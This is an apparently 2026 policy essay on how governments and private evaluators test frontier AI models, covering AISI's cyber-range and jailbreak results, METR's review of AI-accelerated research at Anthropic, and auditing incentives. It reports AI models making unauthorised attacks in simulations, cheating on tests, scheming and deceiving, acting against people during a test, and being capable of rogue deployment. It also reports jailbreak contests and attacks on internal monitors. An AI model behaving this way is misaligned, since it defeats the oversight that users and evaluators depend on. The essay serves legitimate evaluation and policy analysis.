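AISI measured the length of a cyber task by how long it would take a human expert. It found that the length of task a model could complete in half of its attempts was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026 it had found that the doubling was speeding up and that the newest models were ahead of its earlier trend.

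Another experiment measured uplift directly. People without a scientific background tried to write a protocol, or step-by-step laboratory instructions, for recovering a virus, some using frontier models and others only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about 54% of the model group did. This is strong evidence that models help novices with the written part of the work. AISI also reports that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but it gives no comparable figure.

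The self-replication result is less alarming than it sounds, because the tasks are simplified versions of what a model would need to do to copy itself across the internet, and even the best models struggled with some of them. They did well on early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, but had trouble installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately doing badly. It found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, though its monitor could have missed hidden reasoning.

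AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. The rise in the time needed to find one, from ten minutes to seven hours, shows that a company can make its model much harder to misuse. But more capable models were not reliably better protected, so a regulator or customer can't infer good safeguards from a model's general ability. AISI concluded that how well a model was protected depended mostly on how much effort the developer had put into safeguards.

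### Simulated attacks in spring 2026

AISI also noted in its December report that models still struggled in mock networks, known as cyber ranges. But in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second. gentic.news reports that it succeeded in two of ten attempts, while Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three. On separate expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, GPT-5.5 (71.4%) and Mythos Preview (68.6%) scored about the same, well ahead of the slightly older GPT-5.4 (52.4%).

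A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. This is weak evidence of improvement, because with so few attempts, two equally able models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. This is better evidence, since no earlier model had completed it.

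AISI also measured how long open-weight models, which anyone can download, take to match closed ones. In summer 2026 it found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. The lag is roughly how long companies that defend networks have to prepare after the first closed model appears, so they now have less time than they had in 2025.

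### Zero Energy

After models beat The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), which draws on AISI's technical report.

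The network has separate sections for corporate, management and research computers. Its defences include a special workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that protects individual machines. The designers of most ranges plant a route for the attacker to find, but the designers of Zero Energy did not. Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no login for the company's systems. It had to recover the scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which would give it control of the Windows machines in that section.

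AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the number of runs; a technical fault unrelated to the model stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

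Twelve successes in a row are much more informative than three in ten. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding all twelve times. The models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments to check them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

The result has important limits. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. Nobody was monitoring the network or responding to the attack. One of Windows' main protections for passwords was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and used no cloud services, unlike most companies' networks.

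AISI also disclosed that it had misconfigured a router, which let the models make their connections appear to come from inside the network and skip the first stage of the attack. This weakens the claim that the models could break into a well-defended company from outside, although real companies misconfigure routers too. It weakens the comparison between models much less, provided that GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same faulty router, because that model failed every time. Repeating the test with the router fixed and a human team defending the network would show how much of the result depended on these conditions.

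### Testing together with the Americans

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. In November and December 2024 they published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In 2025 they looked for weaknesses in both companies' safeguards. In July 2026 they made a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

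A joint test saves time, which matters most before a release. The developer has to arrange access only once, and both teams can work on the same checkpoint. If the institutes test separately, they may receive different versions and then can't tell whether their results differ because of the model or the method. Joint testing also lets them combine their expertise, since AISI works closely with the NCSC and CAISI can draw on specialists from several American agencies.

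Two teams should find more faults than one, but how many more depends on how differently they work. Suppose each team has a 40% chance of missing a jailbreak. If the teams work independently, the chance that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. If they use the same tools and try the same ideas, they will tend to miss the same things, and the chance could stay close to 40%. The teams would probably do best to share access and information about the safeguards but plan their attacks separately.

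Testing Kimi K3 jointly also makes the result more credible. Readers who suspect CAISI of promoting American companies have less reason to doubt a finding that a British institute helped produce, although Britain is not neutral between the United States and China.

Separate tests can confirm each other's results. Both institutes, for example, found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 in separate cyber tests. If they had shared one set of tasks, a flaw in those tasks could have misled both. Joint tests suit unreleased models, where time and access are limited, but separate tests are better for models that anyone can download.

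### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026 the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. He read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors wrote that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They think AI could outgrow people's ability to oversee and control it if nothing changes, though they "remain highly uncertain". AISI also thinks today's safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times (2026, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,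 calls for global action*).

AISI's *Technical primer*, published the day after the letter was written, explains the reasoning. Better AI can do more of the research that produces better AI, which creates a feedback loop. People still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and progress could slow as well as speed up. But if it speeds up, new dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has measured them or tested protections against them. AISI's own experience supports this concern, because two models could already solve the hardest range it had been able to build by December.

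The letter is an expert judgement about the future that goes further than AISI's test results. The tests show that abilities are growing fast, but not how much AI speeds up research inside a company, because most of that evidence belongs to the developers. Liam Byrne, an MP on the committee, pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had found there.

Burnham responded by announcing a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and by calling for an international agreement under Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. He also said AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami. This work is closer to making policy than testing models is. A developer may be less open with researchers who are also drafting the standards for its products, even if those researchers can't enforce them.

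### Whether the findings change anything

There is reasonable evidence that AISI's work leads developers to fix particular faults. Beaumont reports that AISI's biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, and led to fixes. Both companies published their own accounts of the work in September 2025. But AISI and the companies all benefit from describing the cooperation as a success.

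It would be more convincing to compare how long an expert took to break the same model before and after a fix. The rise from ten minutes to seven hours was between two different systems, and developers had meanwhile added several layers of protection for reasons of their own. AISI also hasn't announced on its blog that a developer delayed or cancelled a release because of its findings, though this may have happened privately, with no way for the public to know.

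AISI's findings reach government quickly. In April 2026, soon after the first Mythos Preview results, science secretary Liz Kendall and Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis warned business leaders in an open letter, *AI cyber threats* (2026), that AI models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) links the letter to AISI's analysis. After Zero Energy, the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The five hours in the title presumably refer to the fastest run.

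A warning is an easy decision, and ministers might have sent the April letter on the strength of Anthropic's announcement alone. AISI's work let them say that the government's own researchers had checked. The institute's advice was also one of several reasons for Burnham's November announcement, and he asked for its letter to be published the same day. He told MPs that he had also been talking to the heads of AI companies, who were becoming worried, and that more AI-assisted attacks had been reported to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined.

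### Criticising the companies that provide the models

An institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason to avoid criticising them publicly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* doesn't name the models it covers, and AISI wrote that it did not intend to compare developers. AISI found that some recent systems failed against simple, widely available jailbreaks, while others resisted experts for hours. A hospital choosing between two of those systems would want to know how each one performed, but AISI told only the developers.

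In 2026 AISI began to name models more often. Many of the named results are about hacking ability, where a high score doesn't necessarily embarrass the developer because it also advertises the model's capability. In September, however, AISI released its unflattering finding that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations. It has also published a study of models cheating in its tests and an account of how an Anthropic model acted against real people during a test.

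OpenAI did not cut off the institute after the September report. Nine weeks later, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards disabled. This is evidence that a tester relying on voluntary access can sometimes publish bad news and keep that access, though one case doesn't prove that criticism is always safe. A harder test would be a finding that threatened a major release, such as a conclusion that the model's safeguards were too weak for it to be sold. AISI has not had to announce such a finding because it does not approve or reject models.

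In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the UK's AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days.

### Should it build an assurance industry instead?

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) treat that interruption as a reason for AISI to depend less on early access. They want AISI to help build a British assurance industry of companies that test AI systems and check safety claims for paying customers. AISI would provide shared testing software and help government buyers decide what to require, particularly for essential services such as power and water. The UK Accreditation Service, which checks the competence of testing bodies, could then certify companies that met the requirements.

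The proposal would spread AISI's knowledge to the many organisations that use AI but will have no direct contact with its researchers. It would also give Britain some testing capacity that a foreign government can't interrupt. The government estimated in 2025 that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, up from a little over £1 billion now. The estimate assumes that the government takes the right measures to support this growth.

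Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's remit, and that the institute must not overstretch its technical staff. The staffing problem is harder. The people who could write requirements for an assurance company are largely the same people who build ranges like Zero Energy, and their advice is valuable because they have worked with models that others haven't seen. If AISI gave up much of that work, its knowledge would soon be out of date. AISI would also have to avoid judging companies it had helped to set up, which is a good reason to leave certification to the accreditation service.

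A more modest version seems practical. AISI could publish methods and train outside testers while keeping most of its researchers on frontier models. Assurance companies could take over routine checks of products, such as whether a hospital's chatbot follows its instructions. These companies would still need developers to give them access to unreleased models, and they would have less to offer in return than a government does.

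## The case for private evaluators, and how governments use them

Private evaluators can gain access to developers' internal models without having classified knowledge to share or a government behind them. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the non-profit METR assess the AI agents they were using internally, and gave it access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes this pilot. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing. METR therefore examined systems that the AI Office has no clear right to see, because EU law barely covers models that their developers never sell.

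### Why use private evaluators at all

The best private evaluators have rare skills, and they can hire without civil-service pay limits. METR's donors committed about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. Much of its work takes very few people. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. Another METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, later did the same at OpenAI.

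Outside evaluators sometimes find a problem while the developer can still fix it. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing that version because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic published the advice in its report on the model and released a later version.

Private evaluators can also work quickly. METR ended an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic on 29 October 2026 and published its findings a week later. A regulator that has to state its legal basis and hear the company's defence can't move at that pace.

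Private evaluators can also criticise a company by name. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report's evidence alone. Three months after publishing this criticism, METR got deeper access to the company than before.

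No single government controls METR, which works with AISI, the AI Office and a consortium run by NIST. But when the White House asked developers in September to keep new models from AISI, it could have asked them to keep the models from METR too, and they might well have agreed.

METR is also small. Its website lists about 25 technical staff, not counting its leaders, which is too few to test every frontier model for every risk. Small organisations that hold secrets attract attackers too. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for public models and used up a lot of its credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses.

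### Who they are and who pays them

| Organisation | What it does | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests what agents can do and whether developers could lose control of them; reviews developers' risk reports | Donors, AISI and a small AI Office contract; developers supply free use of models |
| Apollo Research | Tests models for deception | Foundations, especially in its early years |
| Irregular | Tests models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | Investors, and developers that buy its tests |
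| Gray Swan | Runs contests to break models' safeguards; sells security tools | Investors and customers, including developers |
| Accenture | Evaluates Anthropic's models from inside the company | Anthropic |
| AVERI | Promotes audits of frontier developers, but does not audit them itself | Foundations and individuals, including some AI company staff |

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. In an earlier post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder wrote that it was open to donations from developers' staff if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The founder also acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", partly because developers gave it free use of their models. They still do, so a developer could make METR's research more expensive by withdrawing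 that access.

The commercial evaluators have closer ties to AI companies. Irregular had raised $80 million from investors by September 2025, and its customers include the companies whose models it tests. Zico Kolter, one of Gray Swan's founders, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties don't make the evaluators' results wrong. In a contest that Gray Swan ran with AISI in spring 2025, participants made about 1.8 million attempts to trick AI agents into breaking their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. Readers can treat this as strong evidence of weak safeguards, because the contest's sponsors had no reason to want so many failures.

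Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to make outside audits of frontier developers normal. AVERI proposes four levels of assurance, from a short audit with limited access to continuous checking that would work even if the company were trying to deceive the auditor.

The consulting company Accenture is by far the largest of the six. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Embedded evaluators work inside the AI developer with access like an employee's, so they can follow a model through training. Faculty, a British AI business that Accenture owns, leads the work.

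Anthropic pays for this directly, though it said when it announced the partnership that pooled or government money would be better. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Less than a month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate.

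Accenture could answer that it doesn't depend on Anthropic's money. Even if it received all of Anthropic's $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But it has a larger interest in selling AI projects to other businesses, which would become harder if its own evaluators found a leading model unsafe.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

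METR's investigation of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is the best test so far of what a private evaluator can achieve by agreement. It ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work but no payment. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests.

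Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, where software or a person can check the answer. METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

The main public evidence is an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Scores for Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the tasks were, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models reduced the estimate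 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

Based on the public data alone, progress could have become slightly faster or almost three times as fast. METR's preferred estimate of "about twice" also rests on evidence it could not publish.

METR was confident that Anthropic had not achieved this by increasing its training compute faster. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher named hiring as the biggest factor.

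Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal emoji polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It doesn't contradict the lower figure, for reasons that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the investigation, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

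Models improve because developers use more training compute and because they find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If total progress doubles to four units while compute still contributes one, better methods must contribute three. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and computers for experiments. If both matter equally, a simple model is

rate of finding better methods ∝ √(researchers' work × experiment compute)

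With the same computers, researchers must do nine times as much work (3²) to find methods at three times the rate. Cotra's own range is four to nine times as much at the start of the acceleration, and perhaps ten by now, because researchers find the easiest ideas first. The model is too simple to confirm the poll, but it shows how a researcher could feel ten times faster while the company's models improve only twice as fast.

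### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published assessment, but it could not hide that it had done so. METR discloses in the opening statement of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions. The missing material includes estimates of progress in training methods, forecasts, and details of what might slow research down. As Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this finding on trust because the details about possible slowdowns were redacted.

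Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, and METR would not want to speed up the race it is studying. But the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider can't tell which purpose a particular redaction served. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get any report at all, but supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version.

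The review had other weaknesses. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict check that person's work. Accounting rules would normally require an auditor to leave an audit while discussing a job with the client. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

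### The public report and the private one

In its public risk report of August 2026, as Brinsa recounts, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled its pace. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup of just under two times, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher. But it also said it was "plausible" that the overall speedup had passed two. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration, because "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

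The difference of 0.03 matters because two was the threshold in Anthropic's own safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress", which is meant as an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, on the basis of the progress it expected. The company had already told investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, so the timing doesn't prove that METR changed the company's mind.

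METR could make this comparison only because it had read both versions. Someone who had read only the public report would have had no reason to suspect that the private one was worded less confidently. Anthropic had shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR since METR's first review of this kind, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Seven weeks before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) answered no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. By comparison, an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a client would generally have to stay off the audit.

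METR's finding about the risk report partly answers this criticism, since a captured evaluator would probably have let the wording pass. But Gyges is right about authority. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and employee-like access, and it can't veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). It can still require redactions of some sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), and nothing obliges it to keep them there. METR doesn't claim to be a regulator either. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR never intended to claim that it had audited anyone or was providing meaningful oversight.

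### How public bodies use private evaluators

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice gives private evaluators their widest role. A provider that signs the safety chapter must have independent outside evaluators, as well as its own staff, test a systemic-risk model. The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, good information security, and an agreement to protect the provider's secrets. They may not depend on the provider financially or through its management.

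The Code allows a provider to skip the outside tests in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The second is when the provider looked early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. In the second case, it must treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

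Both exceptions are reasonable, but they could end up covering many models. Under the first, the provider makes the initial judgement about whether its new model is similar enough to an old one. The second depends on how many evaluators exist, and there are few. A provider that offered a low fee or a very short testing period might truthfully report that nobody suitable had applied. The AI Office could prevent this by asking to see the terms of the call for evaluators.

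The AI Office also hires private evaluators itself. METR has a small contract to advise the office on assessing the risk of losing control of a model, and in 2025 the Commission put out a tender worth about €9 million for technical help with AI safety. Under the Act, any experts the office appoints to evaluate a model must be independent of every provider, not only the one under investigation. A strict reading would exclude evaluators that rely on developers for their income, including some of the most experienced.

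In the United States, NIST has announced that CAISI has a research and development agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. OpenMined builds software that lets one organisation run calculations on another's data without seeing it. This could help with testing when the government doesn't want to reveal its secret questions and the developer doesn't want to hand over its model.

AISI uses private evaluators mainly as research partners. It worked with Irregular to study how computing budgets affect the results of cyber tests, and it helps fund METR. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, independent evaluators and several other national institutes use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. New evaluators can use it instead of building their own.

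The White House Accord goes further on paper than any of these arrangements, because its six signatories have to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. But the minimum standards for their internal controls aren't due until the end of January, so a company will choose its auditor before anyone has settled what the auditor should check. Anthropic describes the pledge as a partnership with "auditors or evaluators". On that wording, a company could meet it with model tests alone.

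### Three state laws

| Law | In effect | Main duties | Role of outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | Developers disclose how far they used them |
| New York RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None required |
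| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audit from 2028 |

California and New York rely mainly on disclosure. New York's rules cover developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and set fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

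Disclosure is cheaper than an audit, and it lets journalists and rival experts look for weak claims. But Anthropic's August report was a detailed disclosure, and it still took someone with access to the private version to show that the public wording was too confident. This is the best argument for the Illinois approach. The strongest objection is that the audit industry is still very young, and a required audit by someone unqualified could give a developer undeserved credibility. Illinois has given the industry until 2028 to grow, though at the current pace developers will have replaced their models several times by then.

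### Who should choose the auditor, and who should pay?

Financial auditing has dealt with this conflict of interest for more than a century. A company's auditor is supposed to protect investors, but the company pays the bill. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. (Accenture, as it happens, began as Andersen's consulting business and had separated from it shortly before.)

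Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It bans auditors from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, and requires the lead partner on an audit to be replaced after five years. Independent directors, rather than the managers whose work is being checked, choose the auditor. A new public board, funded by a levy on listed companies, inspects the auditors. Companies still pay their own auditors, so the conflict of interest remains. In 2023 the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed, though they deliberately choose risky ones.

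No rules like these protect AI evaluation. A developer can choose its evaluator, buy other services from it and replace it after a bad report. Governments could organise the market in at least three ways.

**Accreditation by a public body.** Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the UK Accreditation Service certify private evaluators. Certification would keep out incompetent ones, and it could begin with information security, which METR's near-misses show is a concern. It would not stop a developer from picking the most lenient evaluator on the list. Licensing did not prevent the Enron scandal, even though every large accounting firm was licensed beforehand.

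The usual reply is that accreditation can come with conditions such as a ban on consulting and regular rotation. A stronger remedy is to take the choice away from the developer. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories began to pollute less. The result supports Anthropic's own view that pooled money would be better, although it doesn't show how much the central fund achieved alone, because the researchers changed several things at once.

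Pollution, however, has an agreed unit of measurement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse", because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control. An accreditation scheme that prescribed today's methods could make poor ones permanent. It would be safer to certify an evaluator's security, statistical competence and independence, and leave the choice of tests open.

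The Trump administration may allow an industry self-regulatory organisation, Daws reported. Such a body could draw on AI companies' best engineers and change its rules within weeks. It could also collect a levy from every member and assign the evaluators itself, so that no evaluator would have to please a particular developer. But the members would still share an interest in cheap tests and lenient standards.

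American accountants tried something similar before 2002, with the big firms reviewing each other's work. In January 2002, a month after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte completed its review of Enron's auditor, Andersen, and found that its quality controls met the profession's standards. The stockbrokers' body, which defenders of self-regulation cite, has worked for decades, but a government regulator approves its rules and can overturn its decisions. An AI version without that oversight would be more like the accountants' arrangement.

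If government employees do all the testing, no developer pays them or can replace them after an unfavorable report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The difference that most bothers Gyges is that bank supervisors have a regulator with legal powers behind them.

Public testers have conflicts of interest too. CAISI belongs to a department that promotes American industry, and British ministers want AI companies to invest in Britain. Officials may also fail to use their legal powers. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had found problems at the bank but had not acted forcefully enough. If only governments tested AI models, there would be no outside testers, who are best placed to notice such a failure. The AI Office also has too few people to do all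 the testing itself.

Supporters of public testing may reply that a court or parliament can question an official in ways that it can't question a contractor. That is a good reason for officials to decide who tests a model and to receive the full results, but officials don't have to run every test. A public body could collect a levy from developers, assign a private evaluator to each model and repeat a sample of the tests with its own staff. If each of the Accord's six signatories paid $20 million a year, the levy would raise $120 million, and no developer would pay its own evaluator.

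## Can evaluators get access without legal force?

Even if a public body had a skilled evaluator for every frontier model, the evaluator would still need access to the model. Supporters of voluntary agreements think developers will provide it without a law. For them to be right, the agreements must give evaluators deep enough access, early enough to matter, to every model that needs testing. A single refusal could prove them wrong if the model were dangerous enough.

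Until the autumn of 2026, evaluators had a fairly good record of getting access voluntarily. In June, Anthropic launched two versions of one model: Fable 5, which has filters that block high-risk answers, and Mythos 5, which lacks some of those filters and is only for vetted organisations. According to Quartz, Anthropic said that the US government, AISI and private organisations had spent thousands of hours trying to break the models' safeguards before launch. No law required Anthropic to let AISI take part.

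### The White House request

The US government had already shown in June that it could cut off foreign access. Days after the launch, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. The controls ended on 30 June. Anthropic said that day that some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 with the government's approval, and that it was still working with the government on access for others, including foreign partners.

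On 1 September Anthropic put Fable 5.1 on general sale and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had not submitted Mythos 5.1 to AISI, although American testers had received it. Jones (2026) writes in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. AISI did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that week.

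Anthropic launched another model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, and OpenAI launched two more, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked the companies not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that the government made the request "because they're American companies" and because it wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models.

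On 11 October, 17 days after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it and that AISI could again receive unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The newspaper credited lobbying by the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). By then Mythos 5.1 had been in use for 40 days.

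### What is documented

Anthropic confirmed in its announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations and that the company was coordinating wider access with the US government. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have the model.

The evidence for the request comes from unnamed sources. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that Politico cited one person familiar with the matter and one senior US official. A British official then confirmed the story to Bloomberg. The White House very likely made the request, since the sources include officials from both governments. But these reports don't say when it did so or how long the US review would last.

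It is less clear why Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, says the Financial Times reported that Anthropic "declined" to submit it. Politico wrote only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the White House's request, while Butcher writes that a White House order prompted the decision. The model came out more than three weeks before the request became public, so the company may have been following an earlier instruction or anticipating one.

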